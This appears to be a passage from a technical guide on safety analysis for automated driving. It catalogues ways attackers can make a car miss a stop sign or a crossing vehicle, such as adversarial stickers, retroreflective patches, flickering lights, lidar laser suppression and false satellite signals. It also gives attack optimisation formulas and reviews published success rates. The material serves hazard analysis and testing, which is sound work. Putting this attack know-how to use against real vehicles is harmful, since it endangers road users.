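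The last two rows also show that a natural condition and its induced counterpart can differ in mechanism. Wear removes information from the image of a lane marking. The "dirty road" patch that Gupta and Passerone describe looks like ordinary grime but adds misleading information, so the lane detector places the lane too far left and the car follows it. Rain weakens lidar returns across much of the scene, and heavy rain can also reduce the number of correct detections by flooding the road, according to Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*. The laser attack by Cao and colleagues removes the points of a chosen obstacle and can leave the rest of the scene intact, so a monitor that recognises bad weather by a general loss of returns might not detect it. Good performance in rain is therefore weak evidence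 of good performance when an attacker suppresses returns, even though the table lists both conditions in the same row.

### Starting from the weakness

Most research on SOTIF analysis classifies the triggers. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) instead classifies the insufficiencies inside the driving system, so that one measure can address a wider range of triggers. The second pass also starts from the insufficiencies, but uses them to find triggers not yet on the list.

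*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) gives the example of a car that detects a slower vehicle late on a curved road because its radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. An analyst who starts from the narrow field of view, rather than from the slow vehicle, can look beyond this one condition and ask what else might lie outside the radar's view, including something a person leaves there on purpose.

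Other weaknesses are triggered by conditions that weather and ordinary traffic are unlikely to produce. Many cameras read out an image line by line (a rolling shutter), so a light that flickers fast enough leaves stripes in the picture. In the GhostStripe attack, which Gupta and Passerone describe, Guo and colleagues used light-emitting diodes to create stripes that misled sign recognition but that people could not see. Tsuruoka and colleagues designed traffic-sign patches that are retroreflective, meaning they send a headlight's beam back towards the car. The patches are inconspicuous by day and take effect in headlights at night, so a road inspector on a daytime round would probably miss them.

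The analyst can find such cases by following the signal through each sensor. For a lidar, Xing and colleagues distinguish the transmission of the laser pulse, its travel through the air, its reflection and its reception, followed by the recognition stages. At each stage, the analyst asks what physical input could reach the component from outside and what the component would do with it. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences, supply answers that few people would think of unprompted:

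- sound that disturbs the motion sensors in a camera's stabiliser
- a translucent film with coloured spots on the lens
- a drone that holds up a board at a chosen point in the air, so that the lidar detector misses the vehicle ahead
- false satellite signals that shift the position the car calculates for itself

About half the attacks in the survey altered the surface of an object, for example with a sticker. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because researchers can adapt these attacks most directly from earlier work on digital images. The proportion therefore reflects what researchers find convenient and is not a reliable guide to what attackers will do.

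The pass should also include the planning software. Shen and colleagues found no attack on prediction or planning among the papers they reviewed. Yan and Yin report that Wan and colleagues have since built PlanFuzz, a tool that searches for situations in which a planner brakes suddenly or abandons a lane change. Someone who arranged such a situation might not need to deceive the sensors.

The analyst has to search for the patterns that mislead a learned network, much as an attacker would. Following the signal is not enough because, although an engineer can see from a camera's design that it reads line by line, nobody can tell from a network's millions of parameters which patterns will mislead it.

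### How an attacker searches for a pattern

An attacker who wants to hide the stop sign needs a pattern that works throughout the car's approach. At 50 km/h the car covers the last 40 metres in about three seconds, and a camera taking ten pictures a second records the sign nearly thirty times. The sign appears larger in each picture and at a slightly different angle. A pattern that makes the network miss the sign in only one picture will probably have no effect on the car.

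The attacker therefore looks for the alteration that causes the greatest error on average over many views:

δ* = argmax over δ in D of E_t [ L( f( t(x, δ) ), y ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the original scene, here the clean stop sign.
- *δ* is the alteration, for example the colours printed on a sticker, and *δ\** is the best one the search can find.
- *D* is the set of alterations the attacker could really produce, given limits on size, position and printable colours.
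- *t* is one set of viewing conditions (a distance, an angle and a level of light), and *t(x, δ)* is the picture that the camera would take of the altered sign under them.
- *E_t* is the average over all the viewing conditions the attacker considers.
- *f* is the model, and *y* is the correct answer, "stop sign".
- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer.

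If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit", the search instead minimises the loss measured against that answer.

The averaging step is called Expectation over Transformation. According to Gupta and Passerone, Chen and colleagues used it in ShapeShifter, an attack that produced altered stop signs that a widely used object detector consistently mistook for other objects under physical conditions. Digital attacks solve a simpler problem, and Yan and Yin's formula for them limits only the size of the change to the pixels. A physical pattern can be conspicuous, as long as it fits on the sign and still fools the detector when the view changes.

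A tester who applies mud at random estimates how the network performs on typical mud, whereas an attacker looks for the worst pattern in *D*. Suppose that one in a million of the patterns that fit on the sign would hide it from the network. A tester who tries a thousand at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. The attacker learns from each attempt which changes increased the loss, and builds on them in the next. Random testing may therefore estimate the risk from mud accurately but provide almost no information about the risk from stickers.

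The entry should describe the set *D*, for instance "any pattern covering up to a fifth of the sign face", together with the range of views. Both teams can then discuss whether those limits are realistic. Listing each successful pattern separately would be pointless, because a slightly different search would produce another.

### What the attacker has to know

An attacker with *white-box* access has the model itself and can calculate its gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change to each pixel. The simplest step in Yan and Yin's review changes an image x to x′ = x + ε sign(∇g(x)), where *g* is the quantity the attacker wants to increase. The sign of the gradient ∇g(x) gives the direction in which to change each pixel, and ε is the size of the change. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times, and a patch attack applies it only to pixels inside the patch.

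An attacker without a copy of the model may still be able to send it pictures and observe the output. A *query attack* uses this output to guide the search. Some query attacks need the model's confidence scores, while others need only the final label. The shadow search uses particle swarm optimisation, which needs no gradient and moves a group of candidate shadows step by step towards the best ones found so far. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* describes earlier work on lighting that used zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates the gradient from changes in the output.

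A *transfer attack* uses a pattern developed on a substitute model, so it needs no contact with the target. It is the most likely method for someone who has no access to a driverless taxi's software and could otherwise test a pattern only by waiting at the roadside for a taxi to pass.

About two thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed assume white-box access, only 9% assume no access to anything inside the vehicle, and the rest are "grey-box". Shen and colleagues count some attacks that need confidence scores as grey-box, whereas Yan and Yin call such attacks black-box. Because the labels vary between authors, the record should instead state what the attacker needs, such as "the label for about a thousand pictures".

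These requirements affect the feasibility rating, which the security team assigns, but they don't justify leaving a condition off the list. The developer has white-box access and should use it, because a gradient-based search is usually more thorough than any search an outsider could run. The results will overstate what most attackers could achieve, which is acceptable when the aim is to find candidate conditions.

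### Following the error to the vehicle

Both passes produce long lists. Many entries will never endanger anyone, but it is hard to decide which ones to remove. A network's wrong output may not affect how the car drives. If a detector misses an object that is still far away, the car may have time to correct the mistake. A tracker, which links detections from one picture to the next, can bridge a short gap. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate by Jia and colleagues that an attack on camera detection alone could succeed up to 98% of the time and still fail to disrupt tracking.

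Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri are less reassured in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a perception error rarely stays isolated, because planning and control use the output of perception with little or no human oversight, and that combining sensors or optimising the route can amplify the error. The two accounts are compatible, because whether an error dies out or grows depends on its kind and timing and on the software that receives it. The analyst therefore has to trace the error in the particular car.

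Developers often judge perception by a general score for how well the detected objects match the real ones. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, show why a good score does not justify removing an entry. They looked for *adversarial perception errors*, which are mistakes in the perceived scene that score very well on the usual measures and still make the planner fail. In simplified form, they sought

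the largest α for which some perceived scene ŷ has m(ŷ, y) > α and r(τ) < 0

Here *y* is the true scene, and *m* is the perception score, which equals 1 for perfect perception. The drive that results when the planner acts on ŷ is *τ*, and *r(τ)* is negative when the car breaks a driving rule, for instance by hitting another vehicle.

The team first deleted one vehicle from the perceived scene for the whole drive and checked in a simulator whether the car crashed. If it did, they shortened the deletion by repeatedly halving the interval until the car only just crashed. They then made small random changes that restored missing detections and added slight errors of position and orientation. They kept a change only if it raised the score and the car still crashed.

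In one scenario, which resembles the stop-sign junction, the car turns left at a T-junction across oncoming traffic. The team had first adjusted the system until 100 random samples of typical errors in each scenario caused no collision. The crude stage ended with 48 missed detections of other vehicles and 330 correct ones. Refinement reduced the misses to one and raised the correct detections to 389, with an average position error of 6 centimetres, but the car still crashed. The scene scored 0.98 on a standard measure. Across two planners and five scenarios, most of the errors scored above the 99th percentile of what a modern detector achieved on real driving data.

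A hundred samples is not many, since a system that fails 3% of the time would get through them without a failure about once in twenty attempts. Sadeghi and colleagues fed the errors directly into the planner, so they did not show that a sticker or a laser could produce them. Small random changes to the errors soon stopped the crashes, so someone at the roadside would have great difficulty causing such an exact sequence. The team could not calculate the total probability of these errors, although the individual errors were fairly likely under its model of the detector.

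The experiment is useful to the analyst mainly as a method. For each condition on the list, the analyst can measure how the perceived scene changes, insert errors of that kind into a simulation with the real planner, and search for the smallest error that makes the vehicle break a driving rule. The halving procedure finds the shortest gap in detection that leads to a crash. In the system that Sadeghi and colleagues tested, the tracker dropped an object after one second without a detection. If a directed light can blind a camera for only a fifth of a second and the shortest dangerous gap is two seconds, the analyst can take the condition off the list until the tracker or the planner changes.

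The analyst should remove a condition from the list only if no error it could plausibly cause, at any moment of the manoeuvre, leads to hazardous behaviour. A high average score does not establish this. A test in which the car behaved safely does not establish it either, unless the test included the worst timing. The analyst should keep the condition on the list if they can't tell.

### The entries for the stop sign

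The car in the running example reads the stop sign with a camera, detects other vehicles with lidar and carries a map that marks the junction. The two passes might produce these entries:

| Condition | Pass | Weakness it exposes | Possible hazard | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud, leaf, snow or sticker over part of the sign face | First | Network misses or misreads the sign | Car enters the junction without stopping | Keep |
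| Shadow edge across the sign face | First | The same | The same | Keep for hours of direct sun |
| Light directed onto the sign | First | Network misreads the sign | The same, or the car speeds up | Keep |
| Light directed into the camera | First | Camera loses the image | Car enters without stopping | Keep if the light can outlast the car's memory of the sign |
| Picture of a stop sign on a roadside display | First | Network takes the picture for a sign | Needless braking and a rear-end collision | Keep |
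| Patterned patch on the approach road | First | Lane detector follows the pattern | Car leaves its lane | Move to the lane-keeping record |
| Suppressed lidar returns from a crossing vehicle | First | Detector misses the vehicle | Car stops, then pulls out in front of it | Keep as a separate hazard |
| Flickering light on the sign | Second | Camera reads the image line by line | Car enters without stopping | Keep |
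| Reflective film that takes effect in headlights | Second | Network misreads the sign at night | The same | Keep and test in the dark |
| False satellite position | Second | Car looks up the wrong place on its map | None while the camera reads the sign | Keep in combination with the conditions above |
| Pattern that hides the sign only at long range | Second | Network detects the sign late | None if enough braking distance remains | Remove and note the distance |

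The display is in the first pass because it has a natural counterpart, an advertisement that happens to show a stop sign. Gupta and Passerone report attacks in which people used electronic displays to show cars false signs or pedestrians.

In the entry for suppressed lidar returns, the car reads the sign correctly and stops at the line, and the danger arises when it sets off again. An analyst who searched only for ways to hide the sign would miss this danger, so the second pass should cover the whole manoeuvre, from the approach until the car has cleared the junction.

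The false satellite position does not by itself stop the car from reading the sign, but it could remove the map's protection against a sticker. Other sensors may keep the car's position correct, though Shen and colleagues list an attack that used false satellite signals against a system combining several sensors. The analyst should therefore check conditions in pairs wherever the safety argument depends on a second source of information. Checking every pair would take too long for most teams.

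According to Patel and colleagues, the next step in a SOTIF analysis is normally to build scenarios around the triggering conditions and derive concrete test cases from them. The remaining entries can go through the same process. For an induced condition, though, the scenario has to put the crossing vehicle where it would do the most harm, because a person who sets up the condition can wait until the vehicle is there.

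### Keeping the list open

Adee and colleagues note that ISO's 2019 list of scenario factors was never meant to be exhaustive. A list of induced conditions also goes out of date faster than a list of natural ones, because people can invent new attacks, while snow covers signs in much the same way every winter. Shen and colleagues recall a 2017 paper which claimed that there was no need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection for automated vehicles. The following year, two papers demonstrated successful physical attacks on camera-based detectors.

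Research since the 2022 survey has continued to add cases. Gupta and Passerone describe posters that blend into the road surface and make a detector perceive objects that aren't there. They also describe objects that an attacker places in the surroundings, away from the vehicle the attack is meant to hide. A team that used the survey as its checklist would have had an entry for a patch on a sign, but that entry would not have included examining the patch under headlights.

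The list of triggering conditions should record its date, the network version and the sources the team consulted. When a new attack appears, the analyst checks whether it falls within an existing entry. A new sticker pattern usually does, and the team only has to repeat its search with the new technique. A retroreflective patch widens an existing entry, because the viewing conditions now have to include headlights at night. An attack that reaches the car in a new way, as sound did when it disturbed camera stabilisers, needs its own entry, and the team has to re-examine every component that might respond to it. The list will grow, but its length does not prove that it covers what an attacker might try.

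## Testing how reliably an attacker can produce them

The analyst has a list of conditions that someone could produce at the junction, but doesn't yet know how often each would work. Published success rates for altered road signs range from 0 to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as a trial and as a success.

### What a success rate measures

When testing a sticker on the stop sign, each trial can be a single picture. The success rate on the *model* is then the share of pictures that the network mislabels. Each trial can also be a complete approach to the junction, and the success rate on the *vehicle* is then the share of approaches in which the car fails to stop. An attack that sends false signals also has a success rate on the *sensor*, such as the share of attempts in which a laser makes a lidar report points in empty space.

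An attack that usually succeeds against the model can still usually fail against the vehicle. If a sticker makes the network misread a sign nine times out of ten, the network will still read it correctly in about three of the thirty or so pictures from the last 40 metres, and one correct reading may be enough to make the car stop. Conversely, a false sign might make the car brake even if the network detects it in only a few pictures.

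Shen and colleagues tested attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, using a platform that relies mainly on simulation. The results for the detector often contradicted those for the whole driving system.

Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, sort the evidence about an attack by how close it comes to real traffic. They propose four levels of concreteness:

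| Level | What somebody has shown | At the stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| I | The weakness exists in a type of algorithm that cars use, but on an unrelated task | A similar network mislabels altered photographs of faces |
| II | The weakness exists on a task that matters for driving | A sign classifier misreads photographs of a stop sign with stickers |
| III | The weakness affects a vehicle or a similar testbed in a safe setting | A car on a closed track misses the sign |
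| IV | The weakness affects a vehicle on the road | A car in service misses the sign |

Most of the reviewed attacks are at level II, including graffiti that misleads a sign classifier. A weakness can appear at level III or IV without anyone having demonstrated it at a lower level, so the lack of a laboratory result does not show that a car is free of it.

The levels rank how realistic the setting is, and even a level III result may not involve hazardous behaviour. Many production cars only display the signs they recognise and leave the driving to a person. Keeping a stop sign off such a car's dashboard and making a driverless car go through a junction on a test track are both level III attacks, but only the second involves hazardous behaviour.

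### Photographs of altered signs

The best-known stop-sign experiment is at level II. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on the 17 most common signs in an American collection and designed stickers to make it read a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". They photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. A picture counted only if the network recognised the clean sign from the same position, which excluded errors the stickers had not caused. Stickers laid out as abstract art worked from all 15 positions, and a graffiti design worked from ten.

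The team then filmed the sign with a smartphone on a car that started about 76 metres away and drove at no more than 20 mph (32 km/h). They ran the network on every tenth frame, and the abstract design produced the intended wrong label in 84.8% of those frames. The car did not respond to the network's output.

The graffiti design failed five times, all within about 3 metres of the sign. A car at 50 km/h can't stop in that distance, so a correct reading there would come too late. For this junction, the overall rate of 67% therefore understates how well the design worked. But the photographs also leave out the distances that matter most, because a car at 50 km/h needs about 40 metres to stop, by the braking formula for the test robot, and the farthest photograph was taken from 12 metres.

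A newer experiment is even more limited in distance. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed patches that follow the edge of a sign and cover, on average, less than a tenth of the picture. Their highest success rate, 92%, was on digital images. For the physical test, they printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, and cropped the photographs before testing the networks on them. The physical success rate was 78.3% on the network they had used to develop the patches and between 43.3% and 51.7% on three others.

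A printed sign 20 cm wide at 1.5 metres fills as much of the view as a 60 cm sign at 4.5 metres. Even the farthest photographs therefore correspond to the last few metres of a car's approach, and the success rate was already falling with distance. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a narrow border can mislead a classifier, but it provides very little evidence about whether the border would affect a car that has to start braking 40 metres away.

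In both experiments the network received a picture already cropped to the sign, but a car first has to find the sign in the whole scene, which is a detector's job. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the detectors of the time withstood the altered stop signs that had fooled the classifier. The evidence came from *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu and colleagues, 2017). However, Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to a detector. An analyst can't use a rate measured on a classifier as the rate for a detector, or the reverse.

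### Drives past altered signs

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, took the attack to level III. The team, from Harman International's automotive security unit, generated about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs, showed them on a television screen and photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres. They then tested the photographs on a different network from the one used to design the signs. About 100 signs fooled that network from more than 90% of the viewing positions. The team chose a final set from these by hand, printed the signs at full size and placed them around a test track in the Negev desert.

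A car with a production sign-recognition system then drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, at different times of day and in different positions within the lane. The team read the system's output from the car's internal data network. Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and they did so on almost every lap.

The 40% is a share of the signs left after selection had removed most of the candidates. An altered sign picked at random would presumably have had a much lower chance of being misread, since the team had expected fewer than 5% to carry over to the car. A sign already known to work had a chance close to 100% on each pass. Using 40% as the probability that a car misreads an altered sign would therefore be wrong in both cases.

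The definition of success also needs checking. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the system reported the intended false speed limit or froze, which it sometimes did for about a minute. If the system did not react to the sign, they counted the attack as a failure, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a valid way to deal with it. That definition makes sense for speed limit signs but not for stop signs, because a car that does not react to a stop sign drives into the junction.

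In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether stickers could make real cars miss traffic signs. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from leading brands in the American market. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits. The researchers used three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector with stickers, and developed each pattern on two freely available detectors, without using the cars' own software. They then drove each car three times past each altered sign of a type it could recognise, at 5 mph (8 km/h), on a rooftop car park in afternoon sun. Every car recognised the clean signs every time.

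| Car and sign | Patterns tried | Patterns that worked | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car, stop sign | 6 | 0 | 0 of 18 |
| Second car, stop sign | 6 | 2 | 6 of 18 |
| Second car, speed limit | 6 | 0 | 0 of 18 |
| Third car, speed limit | 6 | 0 | 0 of 18 |
| Fourth car, speed limit | 6 | 0 | 0 of 18 |

The overall success rate is 6 out of 90, or 6.7%. It is 17% for stop signs, 33% for stop signs on the second car, and 100% for each of the two patterns that worked there. The overall rate is the chance of success for an attacker who picks a method and a car blindly. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign from the second car will use one of the working patterns, so the overall rate understates the risk to that car.

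The success rates reported in the original papers poorly predicted results on the cars. They averaged 51.6% for patterns developed on one model and tried on another. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a reported rate of 18.9% supplied one of the two working patterns. None of the original teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from those teams. The rebuilt versions performed about as well as the originals or better on the models, so errors in rebuilding them are unlikely to explain the mismatch.

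Three runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If all three succeed, the exact binomial 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) is 29 to 100%. If all three fail, it is 0 to 71%. These intervals can be computed even when every run has the same result, although Wang and colleagues say they cannot compute significance for a single pattern because its results do not vary.

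The table as a whole better supports their argument that further runs would change little. If the patterns had worked about one time in five, roughly 38% of them should have had exactly one success in three runs, and none did. Morgulis and colleagues saw similar consistency from lap to lap. A pattern apparently gives the same result each time on a particular car in particular conditions. If so, a working sticker would cause the systematic failure across a fleet that ISO's 2019 text treats as unacceptable, with every car of the model missing the same sign on every pass.

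It is less clear how far the results extend to other cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts all sales of five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four. Because the two cars that read stop signs responded so differently, one model is weak evidence about a whole brand.

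Making a car detect a sign that isn't there seems to be easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that resemble logos or street art but that a network detects as a traffic sign. They call the method DiffSign. The team filmed the 60 by 60 cm posters from up to 30 metres away. Across all conditions, a detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames. The rate for a false stop sign was 85.4% in sun, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night, while the rate for a false speed limit sign stayed above 96% in all three.

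Ma and colleagues then drove two production cars past their posters on a sunny afternoon, ten times in each scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or to one side. An observer in the back seat watched the display. The two false signs were a 5 km/h speed limit and a "Children Crossing" warning. The overall success rate was 97%.

Ten runs can produce only multiples of 10%, so the 97% must combine several scenarios. For example, 29 successes in 30 runs would round to 97%, with a 95% interval from 83% to just under 100%. The result is strong evidence that such posters can fool production cars in good light. The team tested false stop signs only on separate detectors and in simulation. In the car tests, the observer recorded what the cars displayed rather than how they drove.

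### What the car remembers

Hiding a sign is harder than inventing one, perhaps partly because cars keep signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, then drove past the place where it had been. Even after a minute, three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Trackers, by comparison, typically keep an object for no more than three seconds. Wang and colleagues call this effect *spatial memorisation*. The car stores a sign's type and location until it has passed that location, however long this takes.

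For a car with such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could read it. An attacker who wants to invent one has to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues express this in two formulas:

hiding = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

inventing = 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ

with k = d / (n v t)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *d* is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, and *n* is the number of equal stretches into which the tester divides it.
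- *f₁* to *fₙ* are the attack's success rates on the model in each stretch.
- *v* is the car's speed.
- *t* is the time the car needs to see a sign before memorising it.
- *k* is the number of chances to memorise the sign in each stretch.

Suppose the car can detect the sign from 30 metres, travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and needs half a second to memorise a sign. With six stretches of 5 metres, k = 30 / (6 × 10 × 0.5) = 1, so the tester simply multiplies the six rates. For SIB, one of the three hiding methods, Wang and colleagues measured rates of 84.6%, 56.6%, 82.0%, 99.2%, 100% and 100%, from the nearest stretch to the farthest. These rates average 87.1%, but their product is 39%.

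That product is the chance that the car passes the sign without ever reading it. This is too strict a test of the attack on the stop-sign car, because reading the sign 3 metres from the line would be too late to prevent the hazard. With a response time of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 15 metres to stop. The attacker therefore only has to hide the sign until the car is 15 metres away, and the chance of doing so is the product of the three farthest rates. The table gives both products for the three methods, including Eykholt and colleagues' RP2.

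| Method | Average rate on the model | Hidden for the whole approach | Hidden until too late to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 0.7% | 65% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 39% | 99% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 0.1% | 1% |

RP2's average is only about nine points above FTE's, but RP2 is far more dangerous at this junction because it works best at long range. The middle column is also useful because a late reading would still make the car brake and might reduce the severity of a collision. All these rates are for attackers with full access to the model. The analysis also assumes that the car cannot see the sign from beyond 30 metres. If it could, an attack would have to work at those distances too.

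The formulas treat each chance to read the sign as independent. If a sticker that works at one distance tends to work at the next, the true rate for hiding is higher than the product, though for SIB it could not exceed 57%, its lowest rate in any single stretch. The results also depend on the memorisation time *t*, which was at most one second, the shortest time that Wang and colleagues tried, and may be much less. If *t* were a quarter of a second, the 39% for SIB would fall to 15%.

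Speed has a similar effect. At 8 km/h a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four at 50 km/h. If a sticker had an 80% chance of hiding the sign in any given second, it would hide the sign for the whole slow approach less than 1% of the time, and for the whole fast one about 45% of the time. The low speed in the rooftop tests was a sensible precaution, but it may have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. Faster driving also blurs the camera images, which could weaken the sticker's pattern or the car's ability to read the sign.

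Spatial memorisation cannot account for all the failed attacks on the production cars. The first car in the table did not retain the stop sign in any memory test, yet all six stop-sign patterns failed against it. The second car retained signs for a minute, but two of the patterns still kept it from detecting the stop sign. Spatial memorisation may be a major factor in the low overall success rate, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but the difference between these two cars must have another cause.

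An attacker using a false sign needs to fool the network only once during an approach. A poster with a 20% chance of doing so in each of six stretches would succeed at least once in 74% of approaches. When Wang and colleagues applied their formulas to SIB, using patterns developed on a different model, they obtained 12.4% for the hiding version and 64.2% for the inventing version, although the hiding version had performed better when tested on the model alone.

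A false sign may have no effect on how the car drives if the car detects it too late. Ma and colleagues simulated ten approaches to each of several false stop signs. The car stopped for the DiffSign poster all ten times and never for the older designs, which the detector recognised only at close range. Ten successes out of ten give a 95% interval of 69 to 100% for the stopping rate, so the poster may not stop the car every time.

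A sticker that makes the car read the stop sign as a speed limit sign is a harder case, because the car may read the sign correctly from one distance and wrongly from another. The outcome then depends on whether its software keeps the first reading or the last. Wang and colleagues left this question to future work. A developer can answer it for its own car by checking the code, ideally before booking a test track.

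### Lane markings and laser pulses

A patterned patch on the road can shift the detected lane by any amount, so an attack on lane keeping has no natural yes-or-no outcome. The harm depends on how far the car follows the shift. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane crosses the line after moving 0.9 metres sideways. At 50 km/h, a steady heading error of two degrees would move it that far in just under two seconds, over about 26 metres of road. A test should therefore record the sideways movement over time and whether a driver or another part of the system corrected it.

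Published lane attacks have been tested to different degrees. Morgulis and colleagues note that, as of 2019, nobody had demonstrated Tencent Keen Security Lab's false lane, made with stickers on the road, in real driving conditions. Fernández Llorca and colleagues assign level II to an attack that misleads a steering network with painted lines, and level III to another lane attack because its developers ran it on a small testbed vehicle. The level III attack relied on tampering with the network's training data, so someone with only patterned film could not repeat it.

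Lidar was the second most common target, after cameras, in the research that Shen and colleagues surveyed. For a laser attack that suppresses the returns from a crossing vehicle, the tester should measure all three kinds of success rate: the share of the vehicle's points that disappear, the share of scans in which the detector misses the vehicle, and the share of trials in which the car under test pulls out in front of it. The tester can't infer one rate from another, because losing half the points may have no effect on the detector or may hide the vehicle completely. The tester should also name the exact sensor and its firmware, because different lidars handle stray pulses differently.

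Range and movement matter more for a laser than for a sticker. From 50 metres away, a sensor opening 10 cm wide covers only about a tenth of a degree, and the attacker has to keep the beam on it while the car moves. Success against a stationary sensor a few metres away is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on a car at speed. In the entry on suppressed returns, however, the car is standing at the stop line while it checks the crossing road, so a test with a stationary lidar is close to the real situation, as long as the crossing vehicle in the test is moving.

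Radar tests also need to distinguish effects on the sensor from effects on the vehicle. A false echo in the raw signal shows that the attack affected the sensor, but it affects the vehicle only if the tracker accepts the echo as an object and the car brakes for it.

### What a usable test report states

A success rate can go into a hazard analysis only if the reader knows what the tester measured and under which conditions. The invented example below involves a patch on the running example's stop sign.

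| Item | What the report states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Model, sensor or vehicle, with versions, and what counts as success | Whole car with its release software and the junction removed from its map; success means crossing the line without stopping |
| Pattern | Who developed it, with what access, and how the tester chose it | Best of 200 patterns developed with full access to the network |
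| Distance | The range over which the car could see the altered sign | From 80 metres to the line |
| Speed | Speed at the start of each approach | 50 km/h |
| Lighting | Brightness, weather and direction of the sun | Overcast, about 7,000 lux |
| Trials | Number of approaches with the pattern and with a clean sign | 30 of each; the car stopped for every clean sign |
| Failures | Each approach in which the attack failed, and where the car detected the sign | 3 failures, with detection at 34, 38 and 41 metres |
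| Result | Success rate with its confidence interval | 90%, with a 95% interval of 73 to 98% |

The trials with a clean sign show how often the car fails without an attack. Removing the junction from the map isolates the camera's contribution. That contribution was also isolated on the rooftop, where no map could have contained the temporary signs. The developer should then repeat the test with the junction back on the map, because it intends to sell the car with the full map.

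The distances in the failures row are worth recording because they let the analyst work out whether the car would also have stopped from a higher speed or on a wet road. If the report gives only a count of failures, someone will have to rerun the test to find out.

Thirty approaches per pattern take a long time. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car for three runs past each of 14 signs, and estimated that thirty runs would take at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed completely. A practical compromise is to try many patterns three times each, then make thirty runs with only the few that work. The runs used to choose a pattern should not count towards its final rate, because a pattern that does best in a few runs usually owes its result partly to luck. Thirty successes in thirty fresh runs would give an interval of 88 to 100%.

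The interval covers only chance variation under the conditions of the test. Thirty laps under one overcast sky test the sticker in only one kind of weather. If the analysis has to cover low sun and headlights at night, each needs its own series of laps. The tester should report each series separately, because an average could hide a condition in which the attack always works.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend that an independent party bound to confidentiality audit the model, with full access to it so that they can study the worst case. They also want audits to include attacks that aim for a particular wrong label and attacks that accept any wrong label. For the stop sign, any wrong label is usually enough to cause the hazard. An exhaustive search for patterns is possible in principle but impractical, so the report should state how long the search ran and why it ended.

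Scientists have not agreed on how large an alteration such an audit should allow. The tester therefore has to take the limit from the entry in the list of conditions, such as a patch covering up to a fifth of the sign face, and report it with the result. Fernández Llorca and colleagues also warn that developers could tune a car to standardised test objects without improving its response to anything else. The same could happen with a fixed set of test stickers, so the auditor should withhold some patterns until the day of the test.

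Finally, the report should state that its rate applies only to approaches where the altered sign is already in place. Otherwise, a reader could mistake the 90% in the example for the chance that the car misses any stop sign, or multiply it by an exposure figure that counts something other than approaches to an altered sign.

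## Checking the record of deliberate interference with sensors and driverless cars

A test can show that a sticker hides a stop sign in 90% of approaches, but not how often people will put that sticker on a sign. The only direct evidence of that is what people have already done to vehicles in service. Journalists and police have documented plenty of crude interference with driverless taxis, and the airline industry has for several years measured the loss of satellite navigation signals, but there is no comparable record for optimised stickers.

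### Patches in public traffic

Searches of the web, the news and the research literature for a confirmed adversarial patch attack on a vehicle on a public road turn up only demonstrations by researchers. These searches are not exhaustive, and they would also miss a case that a company kept private or that nobody recognised as an attack. Apruzzese et al. (2023) looked through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no evidence of a real incident, on the road or elsewhere, that stemmed from adversarial examples.

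Some catalogues list "real-world" attacks on machine learning. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews several, mostly from a list kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. In some cases, academics had attacked a production system without malice, which left it unclear who would want to do so maliciously. The drives that Morgulis and colleagues made past altered signs in the Negev are an example. They belong in the feasibility rating, because counting them as incidents would measure the amount of research being done rather than the frequency of malicious attacks.

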